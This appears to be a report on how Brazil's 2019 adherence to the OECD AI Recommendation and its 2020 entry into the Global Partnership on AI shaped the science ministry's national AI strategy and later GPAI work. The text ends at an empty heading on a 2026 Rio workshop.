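# Brazil, the OECD AI Principles and the Global Partnership on AI: what the commitments did for the science ministry's AI policy

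## What Brazil agreed to in 2019 and 2020

Two of Brazil's international commitments on artificial intelligence are closely tied to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 countries that compares public policies and sets common standards for them. In May 2019 Brazil accepted the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, the first AI standard agreed between governments. In December 2020 it joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), in which governments and experts run joint projects on responsible AI. Brazil was not an OECD member when it made either commitment and still is not.

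In Brazil, AI policy was mainly the responsibility of the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI), which funds research and innovation through bodies such as the research council CNPq and the public company Finep. Until 2020 the ministry was also responsible for communications and was known as MCTIC. In 2021 it based the national AI strategy, the *Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* (EBIA), on the OECD AI Principles.

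### The OECD Recommendation

The OECD Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society had done the preparatory work in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. In June 2019 G20 leaders, including Brazil's, welcomed G20 AI Principles drawn from the Recommendation, so Brazil endorsed much of the content twice within weeks.

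The original version of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines an AI system as any machine-based system that can serve "human-defined objectives" by producing predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Such systems vary in autonomy. The Recommendation then sets out five principles for everyone with a stake in AI, and above all for "AI actors", the organisations and people who play an active part in a system's life cycle, for example by deploying or operating it.

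1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by extending human abilities, reducing inequalities and protecting the natural environment.
2. Human-centred values and fairness: AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy, equality and labour rights, and should build in safeguards such as the capacity for a human to decide.
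3. Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and be able to understand its outcome. Anyone whom the outcome harms should have enough plain information to challenge it.
4. Robustness, security and safety: systems should work properly throughout their lives, under foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. AI actors should keep data, processes and decisions traceable and manage risks at every stage.
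5. Accountability: AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other four principles, according to their roles.

Another five points are for governments only.

1. Invest in AI research and development. Governments should consider long-term public funding, encourage private funding, and support open datasets that are representative and respect privacy.
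2. Foster a digital ecosystem for AI, with the necessary infrastructure and with safe and fair ways to share data.
3. Shape a policy environment that helps trustworthy systems move from the laboratory into use. This includes controlled settings for testing them and a review of existing regulation.
4. Build human capacity and prepare for changes in the labour market, through training, support for displaced workers and dialogue with employers and unions.
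5. Co-operate internationally to share knowledge, develop global technical standards and produce comparable statistics on AI.

The OECD worded all of this loosely. Governments "should consider" public investment and should adapt their rules "as appropriate". The text sets no spending target or deadline and does not require countries to pass any law. Almost any active AI policy will match several of the ten points, so a match is weak evidence that the Recommendation caused the policy.

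### What adherence means

The OECD calls any country that has accepted the Recommendation an Adherent, whether or not it is an OECD member. According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a reprint of the OECD's press release, six non-members (Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania) signed alongside the 36 countries that were members at the time.

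By signing the OECD AI Principles, which are a Recommendation, Brazil made a political commitment but took on no treaty duty. The OECD explains in the current edition of the text that Recommendations "are not legally binding", though it expects Adherents to "do their best to implement them". By contrast, Decisions of the OECD Council bind all members that do not abstain, and international agreements bind their parties. The AI text provides for no sanction, court or complaints procedure if an Adherent does nothing.

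Brazil's government described its position in much the same terms when it accepted a different OECD recommendation, on information integrity, in December 2024. The presidency's communications office, the Secretaria de Comunicação Social, wrote in *Brazil adopts OECD Recommendation on Information Integrity* (2024) that adherence "does not generate direct obligations", but "the country is committed to aligning its efforts with the recommendations". The office was not writing about AI, but its reasoning also applies to the AI recommendation, which belongs to the same legal category.

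Adherents do accept some monitoring. The main tool, according to the OECD's five-year report on the Recommendation (OECD, 2024), is a survey of national AI policies. Twice a year the OECD invites contact points in about 70 jurisdictions to report their initiatives, with details such as budgets and target groups, and publishes the answers in an online database. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives, 850 of them from the Adherents and the European Union. Because governments supply the entries themselves, the survey is better at showing activity than at showing whether a policy works or what inspired it. In the report, the OECD cites the committee that oversees Brazil's AI strategy as an example of co-ordination across ministries. It names Italy, Lithuania, Korea and Türkiye as examples of countries whose strategies draw on the OECD principles.

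The Recommendation is non-binding, but it can still influence law and policy when officials and legislators choose to copy from it. In its 2019 press release, the OECD pointed to its privacy guidelines, which are also non-binding and underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia.

### Why Brazil signed

Brazil most likely signed the OECD AI Principles because it wanted to join the OECD. Co-operation between the two goes back to the early 1990s, according to a European Parliament analysis excerpted in Opportimes' *OECD* (2022), and in 2007 the OECD offered Brazil a closer relationship, which it later named a "key partnership". Brazil formally requested membership in May 2017, as Santana de Jesus notes in *Brazil’s challenge to becoming a member of the OECD*. The request had been pending for two years when Brazil signed the principles.

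A candidate for membership has to show how its policies compare with the OECD's roughly 250 legal instruments, and Brazilian officials treated each acceptance as progress. The best record of this is the Ministério das Relações Exteriores' *Resenha de Política Exterior do Brasil* (2021), a collection of foreign-ministry speeches and notes from the second half of 2020. A note of 7 October, on a meeting with European ambassadors, lists "accession to the OECD" and adherence to its instruments as parts of one reform programme. On 26 October the foreign minister, Ernesto Araújo, told an audience that included the OECD's secretary-general and the science minister, Marcos Pontes, that Brazil had already accepted 96 of 248 instruments. He said he hoped the members would settle their differences over enlargement so that Brazil's accession could begin.

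Araújo was speaking at the launch of two OECD reviews of Brazil's digital economy and telecommunications. He could easily have brought up the AI Recommendation there, but he mentioned AI only in a list of technologies to which Brazil was open. His remarks and the October note both came some seventeen months after Brazil signed the Recommendation, and neither names it. The claim that Brazil signed to help its candidacy is therefore an inference. Of the six non-members that signed in 2019, Colombia and Costa Rica have since joined the OECD and Argentina became a candidate alongside Brazil, which supports the inference. The government may instead have signed because it agreed with a text that committed it to little, or it may have had both motives.

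Brazil's OECD candidacy advanced quickly for a while. In January 2022 the OECD decided to open accession discussions with Brazil, Argentina and four other countries, which the United States welcomed "with enthusiasm", according to Embassy News' *Brasil no clube dos países ricos*. On 10 June the OECD Council approved Brazil's roadmap. Brazil had by then accepted 112 of 257 instruments, according to Mercado&Consumo's *Brasil já aderiu a 112 dos 257 instrumentos para entrar na OCDE*. On 30 September the foreign ministry sent the OECD an initial memorandum of 1,170 pages comparing Brazil's policies with 230 instruments the OECD had selected. Brazil had accepted 108 of these, asked to accept 45 more and not accepted the other 77. According to the Brazilian government's *Memo inicial em números*, 26 committees and working groups then examine the material, with no fixed time limit, before the Council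 decides whether to invite the country to join.

The accession process lost its political backing after the general election of October 2022, when the agenda "was left aside", as Hessel (2023) reported in the newspaper *Correio Braziliense*. President Lula's government neither withdrew the request nor pressed it. The Brasilians reported that one of Lula's ministers, after meeting the OECD's secretary-general in Davos, said that a working group would advise the president on the next steps and that membership was "not an all-or-nothing situation". In a freedom-of-information case that led to the Brazilian government's *Decisão 125/2025* (2025), officials withheld a document on the OECD because it was preparatory to a decision not yet taken. They added that the budget contained no specific provision for meeting accession requirements. The OECD's 2026 list of its 38 members does not include Brazil.

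### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

The text that Brazil accepted has changed twice. On 8 November 2023 the OECD Council rewrote the definition of an AI system. A system's objectives no longer have to be "human-defined" and may be explicit or implicit. The system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, which now include "content" as well as predictions, recommendations and decisions. By adding "content", the OECD made clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI, which produces text or images. The new definition also allows for systems that keep adapting after deployment.

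On 3 May 2024 the OECD revised the principles themselves. It expanded the heading "Human-centred values and fairness" to name the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and privacy. It also added the need to address misinformation and disinformation while respecting freedom of expression, and to guard against misuse. Under the revised principles, people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that threatens undue harm. The OECD moved traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, where the list of risks now includes those to labour and intellectual property rights. The main additions for governments are open-source tools, computing infrastructure, social protection for displaced workers, and co-operation to keep different countries' AI rules compatible. The revised text also explicitly mentions environmental sustainability,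 which was only implied in 2019.

Brazil appears to have carried over automatically as an Adherent to the revised Recommendation, though these documents record no Brazilian act of approval for the 2024 version. The published text lists OECD members but not Adherents, so Brazil's status has to be inferred. In December 2023 the OECD counted 46 Adherents, made up of its 38 members and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. When it announced the revision in May 2024, the OECD (2024) gave a total of 47, "now including the EU", which matches the earlier 46 plus the EU. The revised text also does not require existing Adherents to accept the new wording.

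### The Global Partnership on AI

GPAI grew out of a joint statement on AI that Canada and France issued in June 2018, according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. The G7 countries agreed in May 2020 to go ahead, and the partnership started on 15 June with 15 founders: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.

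GPAI was meant to do practical work, while the OECD text is a list of principles. GPAI's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sets out a plan to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" through research and applied projects. The founders set up four expert working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, and gave the experts an early assignment on the response to COVID-19. Centres in Montréal and Paris would support the projects, and the OECD would host the secretariat. Countries that joined agreed to take part in this joint work, but the statement sets no rules for national legislation.

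The founders did tie that work to the OECD's principles. They promised to support AI that is consistent with human rights, fundamental freedoms and shared democratic values, "as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI". Adhering to the Recommendation was not yet a condition of entry. India, a founder, was still missing from the OECD's list of Adherents in December 2023. GPAI has since merged with the OECD's own AI work, and countries that apply now must adhere to the Recommendation, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Brazil had adhered to it a year and a half before joining GPAI.

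Brazil joined the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) on 4 December 2020, along with the Netherlands, Poland and Spain (Polish government, *Poland joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*). It was the only one of the four not in the OECD. On the same day, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron opened the first meeting of GPAI's ministerial council, which decides on membership.

Poland announced its entry with a ministerial comment and the names of its two experts. The Brazilian record contains much less. Four days after the admission, MCTI (2020) devoted much of its daily bulletin to AI. It reported that a national science week on the subject was about to open in Brasília and that the ministry had attended the launch of an industry group on AI for ships, but it did not mention GPAI. The foreign ministry's collection for those months includes a note on Brazil's becoming an observer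 at the OECD's International Transport Forum, but none on the partnership. On 14 December Araújo gave a speech on digital co-operation with the European Union that covered Brazil's digital laws, strategies and committees, but not GPAI. None of these sources explains what the government hoped to gain from membership. The ministry did mention Brazil's membership in August 2024, when MCTI's *Minister invited to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence meeting in Belgrade* (2024) described the country as a member since 2020 that planned to expand its participation the following year.

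## How the 2021 national strategy used the OECD principles

The science ministry started work on a national AI strategy in 2019, the year Brazil accepted the OECD Recommendation. It issued the strategy, the EBIA, in April 2021 and replaced the text in July. The ministry openly drew on the OECD's work, adopting its definition of AI, naming its five principles as the strategy's foundation and copying some of its advice to governments into the strategy's list of actions. Other parts of the strategy come from Brazilian law, existing government programmes and a comparison with other countries.

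### Drafting the strategy

Brazil's digital transformation strategy had marked AI as a priority in March 2018, before the country signed the Recommendation. The July edition of the EBIA (MCTI, 2021) describes three steps in its drafting: hiring consultants, comparing Brazilian and foreign policies, and consulting the public. The ministry hired the consultants in 2019 through a technical co-operation project with UNESCO, mainly to study the social and economic effects of AI and the policies that might limit its harms. This stage included a questionnaire for academic experts, with questions on ethical principles, international partnerships and the use of AI in health and policing.

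The public consultation ran on a federal website from 12 December 2019 to 3 March 2020 and drew about 1,000 contributions. The ministry had largely settled the strategy's structure when it opened. Digital Watch's *Brazil plans national AI strategy*, a notice of the launch, already mentions all the subjects that became the strategy's nine themes. Contributors could influence what went under each heading but had little visible effect on the headings themselves.

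Drafting continued for about another year. Eliana Emediato de Azambuja, who co-ordinated digital transformation at the ministry, told a workshop on 21 September 2020 that a working group would now begin to organise the proposals with invited experts, according to the Fórum da Internet no Brasil's *Relatório do workshop “Aspectos internacionais para a Estratégia Brasileira de IA”* (2020). The ministry still had to define targets and decide how to carry out the strategy.

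MCTI created the EBIA by ordinance no. 4.617 of 6 April 2021, with the strategy in an annex. It replaced the annex with a new text by ordinance no. 4.979 of 13 July, which has only two articles and includes no explanation of the change. MCTI issued both ordinances alone, although many of the strategy's actions, such as revising the school curriculum or regulating police use of data, depend on other ministries or on Congress.

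### What the ministry took from the OECD

MCTI first mentions the Recommendation in the chapter on method, where it notes that Brazil has adhered to it and summarises four of its five principles, leaving out accountability. The ministry later names all five principles as the basis of the strategy, and it returns to accountability in a chapter on AI governance, with suggestions such as ethics committees and impact reports.

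The ministry also adopted the OECD's 2019 definition of AI, noting that there was no consensus on what AI is. It took from another OECD publication a simple model of an AI system, in which sensors collect data, an "operational logic" processes the data, and actuators change the surroundings. The strategy copied the definition into its text, so its wording did not change when the OECD rewrote its own in 2023. Cavalcante Silva (2023), in *Different regimes of technosolutionism*, thought the ministry had put too little effort into explaining the technology. He counted 34 paragraphs on what AI could bring, against a "quick mention" of the OECD definition.

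The OECD's influence on the strategy's structure is harder to establish. The ministry wrote that it had set its nine themes "in light of" the OECD guidelines. The themes do not follow the five principles, but several resemble the OECD's five recommendations to governments. The table pairs each theme with the closest recommendation and gives its number of actions, as counted in a ministry presentation to Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. The total is 73.

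| Theme of the EBIA | Actions | Nearest OECD recommendation to governments |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation, regulation and ethical use | 12 | Policy environment |
| AI governance | 15 | Digital ecosystem, for data sharing only |
| International aspects | 4 | International co-operation |
| Qualifications for a digital future | 9 | Human capacity |
| Workforce and training | 6 | Human capacity and the labour market |
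| Research, development, innovation and entrepreneurship | 7 | Investment in research; policy environment |
| Use in productive sectors | 4 | No separate recommendation |
| Use in government | 10 | No separate recommendation |
| Public security | 6 | No separate recommendation |

The ministry could have drawn much the same list of themes from its review of foreign strategies. There it found seven recurring subjects: research, skills and work, industry, ethical standards, data and infrastructure, AI in government, and social well-being. Nearly all of them are among the strategy's nine themes, and the review explains the themes on industry and government better than the Recommendation does. The OECD principles were also only one of eight international texts on ethics that the ministry listed. The others included the European Commission's ethics guidelines and the Toronto Declaration on equality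 in machine learning. The OECD principles come first in the list and are the only ones on which the ministry said it had based the strategy.

### Copied actions in the research chapter

The best evidence of direct borrowing is in the chapter on research and development. The ministry summarises the OECD's recommendations to governments, then ends the chapter with seven actions of its own. Three of the seven repeat the summary almost word for word.

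| OECD recommendation of 2019 | Action in the EBIA | Lost on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Promote policies that help trustworthy AI systems move quickly from research to deployment and operation | Promote policies that support an agile transition from research and development to the "development and operation" of AI systems | "Trustworthy"; "deployment" has become "development" |
| Consider investing in open, representative datasets that respect privacy, to support research free of "inappropriate bias" | Promote an environment for AI research and development that is free of bias | The investment in datasets; "inappropriate" |
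| Use the same investment to improve interoperability, the ability of systems to work together, and the use of standards | Improve interoperability and the use of common standards | The investment in datasets |

The odd phrase about moving from development to development appears in both the ministry's summary and its action, which is hard to explain except by copying. Here, at least, the Recommendation clearly shaped the strategy's text.

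The ministry also changed the OECD's advice when it copied it. The OECD proposed that governments pay for open datasets to make research less biased and improve interoperability. The ministry kept this connection in its summary, but in its list of actions it left out the datasets and turned the two aims into separate actions. One of these, "promote an environment free of bias", leaves unclear what to fund. In the governance chapter, the ministry did propose encouraging the use of representative data and making government data easier to obtain, but it allocated no money to either.

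The part of the research chapter closest to the OECD text is its vaguest, but the ministry had more concrete plans. It was setting up eight applied AI centres with the São Paulo research foundation Fapesp and the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee. According to MCTI, each centre would receive R$1 million a year for up to ten years, matched by companies, for a total of R$160 million. The EBIA mentions the centres in the body of the chapter, but they are not among its seven actions, and the programme went ahead separately.

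### Brazilian additions

The OECD principles call for people to be able to challenge a harmful AI decision. Brazil's general data protection law of 2018 (LGPD) already gave people part of that ability by letting them request a review of decisions made only by automated processing of their personal data. Companies must explain the criteria on request, subject to trade secrets, and if they refuse, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. MCTI based much of its discussion of transparency on these rights. It argued, for instance, that people can use the right to a review only if they know a machine made the decision.

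The ministry also tried to work out when a human needs to intervene by comparing two facial recognition errors. If a system wrongly stops a traveller at a border, human intervention is critical because the mistake restricts the person's freedom of movement. If a screen in a shop mistakes a young professional for a pensioner and shows the wrong advertisement, intervention may be unnecessary. The OECD text contains no such examples, so the Brazilian strategy is more useful on this point.

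The ministry returned to facial recognition in a chapter on public security, a subject on which the OECD made no separate recommendation. It cited a study of 151 people arrested with the help of the technology in four Brazilian states between March and October 2019. In the 42 cases with information on race, 90.5% of those arrested were black. At a four-day street festival in Feira de Santana, in Bahia, cameras captured more than 1.3 million faces and produced 903 alerts, fewer than 4% of which led to a warrant being served or an arrest. The ministry proposed supervising police systems, preparing impact reports before introducing them, publishing the results and giving people under surveillance a way to respond. It also called for a data protection law for public security, because the LGPD largely excludes that field.

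The ministry was more cautious about regulation than the Recommendation required. The OECD had asked governments to review their rules and adapt them where appropriate. MCTI wanted further study of AI's effects in each sector and advised against regulation that might "unnecessarily limit innovation", because Brazil was adopting AI only gradually and the new LGPD already dealt with many of the issues. It said that if regulation became unavoidable, it should build on existing law and weigh risks against benefits to the individual. In the governance chapter, however, the ministry accepted the precautionary principle for high-risk uses, with intervention proportionate to the danger.

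This caution was common in 2020. At the September workshop, an audience member asked whether Brazil was heading for an AI law. The law professor Cláudio Lucena thought the subject too broad for a single statute. Fábio Rua of IBM called a law one possible way to prevent ethical lapses. Mariana Canto, of the Recife research institute IP.rec, thought it was too early for a law, but she also pointed out that many ethical principles already existed and asked whether principles alone were enough. The Fórum da Internet no Brasil recorded her question seven months before the EBIA appeared, and critics of the finished strategy later raised a similar concern as their main objection.

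### No mention of GPAI

Brazil had belonged to GPAI for seven months when MCTI issued the July text, but the ministry did not mention the partnership in it. The omission is most noticeable in the chapter on international aspects, where the ministry discusses the OECD, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. It also recommends closer work with Mercosur, with the other BRICS countries (Russia, India, China and South Africa) and in a smaller group with India and South Africa. One of the chapter's four actions is to help the Brazilian state take part in international forums that promote ethical AI, and GPAI is such a forum.

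The timetable may partly explain this. The consultation closed in March 2020, three months before GPAI started, so neither the consultation nor the original list of themes could have reflected the partnership. This is an inference, since the ministry gave no reason, and it does not explain everything. The ministry was still organising the contributions in September 2020, after GPAI had started. The notes to the July text show that someone consulted the OECD's web pages on 6 January 2021, a month after Brazil was admitted to GPAI. The ministry had another chance to take GPAI into account when it replaced the whole annex in July.

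More likely, the ministry updated its references without rethinking the international chapter. That chapter still gives the May 2019 figure of 42 countries that had accepted the OECD principles. Several other notes are dated 9 December 2019, three days before the consultation opened, which suggests that parts of the text were more than a year old when the strategy was published in 2021.

Others involved in Brazilian AI policy knew about the partnership. In July 2021 EMBRAPII, an organisation that supports industrial research, gave the Chamber of Deputies a presentation on its AI innovation network that listed GPAI alongside the EBIA among the network's activities. MCTI's *Relatório de Acompanhamento* (2022), a monitoring report on the strategy, also mentions GPAI as one of the initiatives that a subcommittee on ethics and regulation had noted. The ministry's presentation to Mercosur doesn't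 mention GPAI, although its list of multilateral partners includes the OECD, UNESCO, the G20 and BRICS. The ministry evidently knew of GPAI but gave it no particular role in the strategy.

### Criticism and revision

Critics objected mainly to the lack of a plan for applying the principles. In *Artificial Intelligence in Brazil still needs a strategy*, Gaspar and Curzi de Mendonça, two researchers at the law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas, compared the April edition to a letter of intent. They found no bodies responsible for the actions, no measurable benchmarks and no schedule for review. They argued that the government had done better with its earlier digital transformation strategy, which had indicators for each theme, and its internet of things plan, which came with a governing body.

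Critics singled out an action to encourage transparency and promote "human rights, democratic values and diversity", which they thought read like the introduction to a set of principles. The wording, which is also in the July edition, closely follows the OECD's, so their complaint applies to how the ministry used the Recommendation. The OECD had left each government to work out the details, but MCTI copied the general language without doing so.

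On public security, Gaspar and Curzi de Mendonça thought the ministry had described the dangers of facial recognition well enough but done little about them. The ministry cited a study by the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, but omitted the study's finding that video surveillance had a limited effect on crime. It also left safeguards to unnamed regulators. The critics' own research centre had proposed a specific authority during the consultation, so they were partly defending advice the ministry had not taken.

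The federal audit court, the Tribunal de Contas da União (TCU), had no such stake and reached similar conclusions. In 2021 it examined the EBIA and surveyed 263 federal organisations, 28% of which already used AI. According to TCU's *Utilização de Inteligência Artificial na Administração Pública Federal*, a summary of its 2022 ruling, the strategy's objectives were not specific, measurable, realistic or limited in time. The ministry had set no baseline, indicators or targets, and had not formally established in the strategy the structures needed to run and monitor it. The court ordered further checks on how the ministry was carrying out the strategy.

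Cipriano (2022), in an undergraduate thesis, noted that the EBIA had no budget, deadlines or named actors, whereas Chile's strategy included training measures due by 2030. These criticisms are fair for the great majority of the 73 actions, with at least one exception. In the chapter on government, the ministry undertook to introduce AI in at least 12 federal public services by 2022, a target it took from the existing digital government strategy.

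MCTI called the EBIA a "living document" that the government should constantly monitor, evaluate and adjust, and it expected to break the objectives down into more specific actions later. The April ordinance left the ministry to create the necessary governance. A committee first met on 7 May 2021 and met three more times that year. It approved nine subcommittees in July, one for each theme, and adopted internal rules in September. The OECD later cited this committee as an example of co-ordination.

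The ministry had based its strategy on principles of fairness and accountability without settling what they would mean in practice, which left the subcommittees with basic work to do. The subcommittee on legislation and ethics, led by the software industry association ABES, included Microsoft, IBM and Facebook as well as universities and public bodies. It met in August and September 2021 and chose to begin with a set of recommendations for ethical AI, which first required it to define terms such as ethics and algorithmic bias.

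Progress on indicators was also slow. For its monitoring report, the ministry's team counted 17,800 AI publications by researchers at Brazilian institutions since 2013. The ministry described the count as incomplete and meant only to illustrate possible methods. The count could help track the growth of research, but not whether AI systems in Brazil were becoming fairer, safer or easier to challenge.

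*Brazil’s Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA) of 2024* (Johansson Neto, Farias da Costa and Gaspar, 2024) reports that the ministry began a fuller revision of the strategy's objectives, themes, targets and actions in late 2023. Before finishing the revision, the ministry published a separate AI plan in July 2024 with the budget that the strategy had lacked.

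## Brazil's part in the Global Partnership on AI, 2020 to 2026

Brazil took part in GPAI mainly through individual experts and, from 2024, through a laboratory of the science ministry. Seven Brazilians belonged to GPAI's working groups in 2022 and five in 2023. The laboratory then helped lead a study of generative AI and work in Latin America, and in May 2026 it helped organise a GPAI workshop in Rio de Janeiro. Little is on record about Brazil's first year as a member, and there is no evidence that it held a leading post in the partnership.

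### How GPAI was organised

Before 2024, GPAI's ministerial council made the major decisions. A Steering Committee of five government members and six people from outside government drew up work plans and set up working groups, according to Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. The Montreal centre, CEIMIA, supported the working groups on responsible AI and data governance. The Paris centre, at the French computing institute Inria, supported those on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. Japan later added a third centre in Tokyo, at its communications research institute, NICT.

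Member governments nominated experts to the working groups, and other specialists could apply themselves. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) gives a total of 150 experts, of whom 56% came from science, 21% from industry and 6% from government institutions. The experts spoke for themselves and did not commit their employers or the member governments. Canada and France paid the basic costs of the projects.

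A country could therefore have several experts in GPAI without its government using any of their work. The experts saw this as a weakness. In GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* for 2022, they asked for closer ties with governments and suggested that each government start by adopting a project from the next year's plan.

### Brazilian experts in the working groups

The two annual reports list eight Brazilian experts between them, four of whom appear in both years.

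| Expert | Organisation | Working group | Year listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cesar Alberto Penz | Federal Institute of Santa Catarina | Responsible AI | 2022 |
| Juliana Sakai | Transparência Brasil, a group that campaigns for open government | Responsible AI | 2022 and 2023 |
| Ivan Reinaldo Meneghini | Federal Institute of Minas Gerais | Responsible AI | 2023 |
| Allan Feitosa | Summ.link | Data governance | 2022 |
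| Anderson Soares | Artificial Intelligence Center of Excellence | Data governance | 2022 |
| Márcio da Silva Arantes | SENAI, an industrial training service | Future of work | 2022 and 2023 |
| Laercio Aniceto Silva | CERTI, a technology research foundation | Innovation and commercialisation | 2022 and 2023 |
| Norberto Ferreira | CPQD, a telecommunications research centre | Innovation and commercialisation | 2022 and 2023 |

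None of the eight was listed as working for MCTI. Brazil had five of the 150 experts in 2023, roughly an even share among GPAI's members, but it no longer had anyone in the data governance group. No Brazilian co-chaired a working group in either year. The co-chairs in 2023 came from Canada, France, the United Kingdom, Slovenia, Germany, Spain and Singapore.

There is no sign that Brazil held one of the five government seats on the Steering Committee, but this is hard to confirm because the annexes to the annual reports list experts rather than governments. The experts' contributions are also hard to trace, since GPAI listed experts by working group and not by project. In August 2024 MCTI wrote that Brazil had contributed to GPAI projects, but it did not name any.

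### The merger with the OECD's AI work

At a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024, GPAI's ministers agreed to merge the partnership with the OECD's work on AI and keep the GPAI name. GPAI (2024) proposed the merger in a concept note to reduce costs and duplication. Every OECD member that had not joined GPAI became part of it, which brought the total to 44 countries (OECD, 2024). The ministers also combined GPAI's experts with the OECD's expert network, and the joint group now has more than 500 people.

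GPAI's Council of ministers and senior officials still sets its general direction, but the Plenary now makes most decisions. The Plenary meets twice a year to approve the work programme, endorse policy papers and admit new members. A smaller Steering Group prepares proposals between meetings. Businesses, trade unions and civil society groups can speak in the Plenary but have no part in its decisions, as the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* explains.

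The merger gave Brazil a formal say in the OECD's AI work without requiring it to join the OECD. GPAI (2024) promised in the New Delhi declaration that all members would participate equally, "without distinction or disparities", whatever their OECD status. Members admit newcomers and choose priorities by consensus, so Brazil, like any other member, can in principle block a proposal.

This equality has limits. GPAI membership does not give Brazil a seat on the OECD Council, which controls the text of the AI Recommendation. The merger also reduced the share of GPAI member countries outside the OECD, from six of 28 to six of 44. The six were Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. GPAI has since admitted Malta and Saudi Arabia, so eight of its 46 member countries are now outside the OECD. The European Union also takes part.

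### The invitation to Belgrade

On 13 August 2024, six weeks after the New Delhi summit, Serbia's ambassador invited Brazil's science minister, Luciana Santos, to the next GPAI meeting, in Belgrade. Santos replied that Brazil had taken part in GPAI's "high-level technical meetings" since 2020 and that the working groups' projects matched the country's priorities.

She also announced a larger role for the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC), a research unit of the ministry. She said that from 2025 LNCC would "begin operating as the National Artificial Intelligence Institute within GPAI", but did not explain what this status involved. GPAI still has only three support centres, in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo, so the status did not make LNCC a fourth.

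Brazil attended the Council meeting in Belgrade on 4 December, but the minister did not lead its delegation. The meeting record lists José Mauro da Fonseca Costa Couto as Brazil's head of delegation (GPAI, 2025). Couto was Brazil's ambassador to Serbia. He had taken up the post by May 2022 (Serbian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Thanking Brazil for its support in international organisations*, 2022) and paid his farewell visit in August 2025 (Serbian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Jović confers with Brazilian Ambassador*, 2025). Brazil could take part in the decision through a diplomat already in the city, but this doesn't suggest that the meeting was a high priority for the ministry.

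The delegations' main task was to agree on a joint declaration. Someone suggested adding a reference to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which GPAI's ministers had endorsed in New Delhi before the other OECD countries joined. The chair left it out because the members did not all agree. GPAI did not record which countries took which side, so Brazil's position is unknown. On 26 December the Serbian news agency Tanjug (2024) reported that all 44 member states, which included Brazil, and the European Union had approved the declaration.

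### LNCC's study of generative AI and work

LNCC's Artificial Intelligence Institute, IIA-LNCC, dates its participation in GPAI from 2024. In *GPAI*, the institute says it was directly involved in two working groups, responsible AI and the future of work, but it does not name a project in responsible AI. Its work on employment is much better documented and is the clearest case of a Brazilian contribution to a GPAI project.

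The project began as a proposal to study how generative AI was affecting the South American labour market, and GPAI included it in its 2024 work plan. Fernando Schapachnik of the Fundación Sadosky, an Argentine technology foundation, led the project with Fabio Porto, who co-ordinates IIA-LNCC. Porto was not on the 2023 list of experts but had joined the future of work group by the time the study appeared.

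The main report covers Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico, but not Brazil. *Voices of change* (Scasserra, De Marco and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 60 interviews with workers, employers, union leaders and business associations. It covers customer service, graphic design and photography, journalism and copywriting, and software development. It did not find enough evidence to confirm mass job losses. Employers were changing tasks and, in some cases, expecting workers to produce more. Workers were mostly learning to use the tools without help from their company or the state. Earlier studies had predicted that AI would replace a lot of work in software, but the interviews suggested it was mostly complementing programmers.

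Five Argentines wrote the report, and Porto helped steer the project. GPAI had planned the study before the merger, so its member governments did not have to approve the text and it does not represent their position.

LNCC carried out a separate survey for Brazil. *Generative AI and the transformation of Work in Latin America* (Bonifácio, Schapachnik and Porto, 2025) describes an online questionnaire for employees and employers in similar occupations, plus sales. The institute discussed the design with IBGE, the national statistics agency, and wrote its own software to control the security of the answers. Business associations and journalists' organisations then sent the questionnaire to their members in September and October 2024.

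The researchers had expected to reach about 10% of the 75,000 companies that belonged to their partner organisations, but only 34 companies took part. The first section was completed by 95 people, and 69 reached the end. Half of the employees worked in journalism or content production, and 59% had a postgraduate qualification. Almost 62% of the employers' responses came from the city of São Paulo. The researchers had to discard the answers about which occupations each company employed, because many small firms appeared to have ticked all of them.

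Of the 46 employees who answered the questions on generative AI, 39% used it in their daily work and 85% said their employer was not investing in training. About four people (9%) had seen colleagues lose their jobs because AI had taken over their tasks. Bonifácio and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that their choice of partners had biased it. Researchers could use the survey to choose questions for a larger study, but its percentages do not describe Brazilian workers in general.

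The research covered a subject on which governments should act under the OECD principles. Bonifácio and colleagues recommended that companies provide structured training and adopt clear rules on AI. There is no sign that MCTI or another ministry used their findings to make policy.

### The 2026 workshop in Rio de Janeiro

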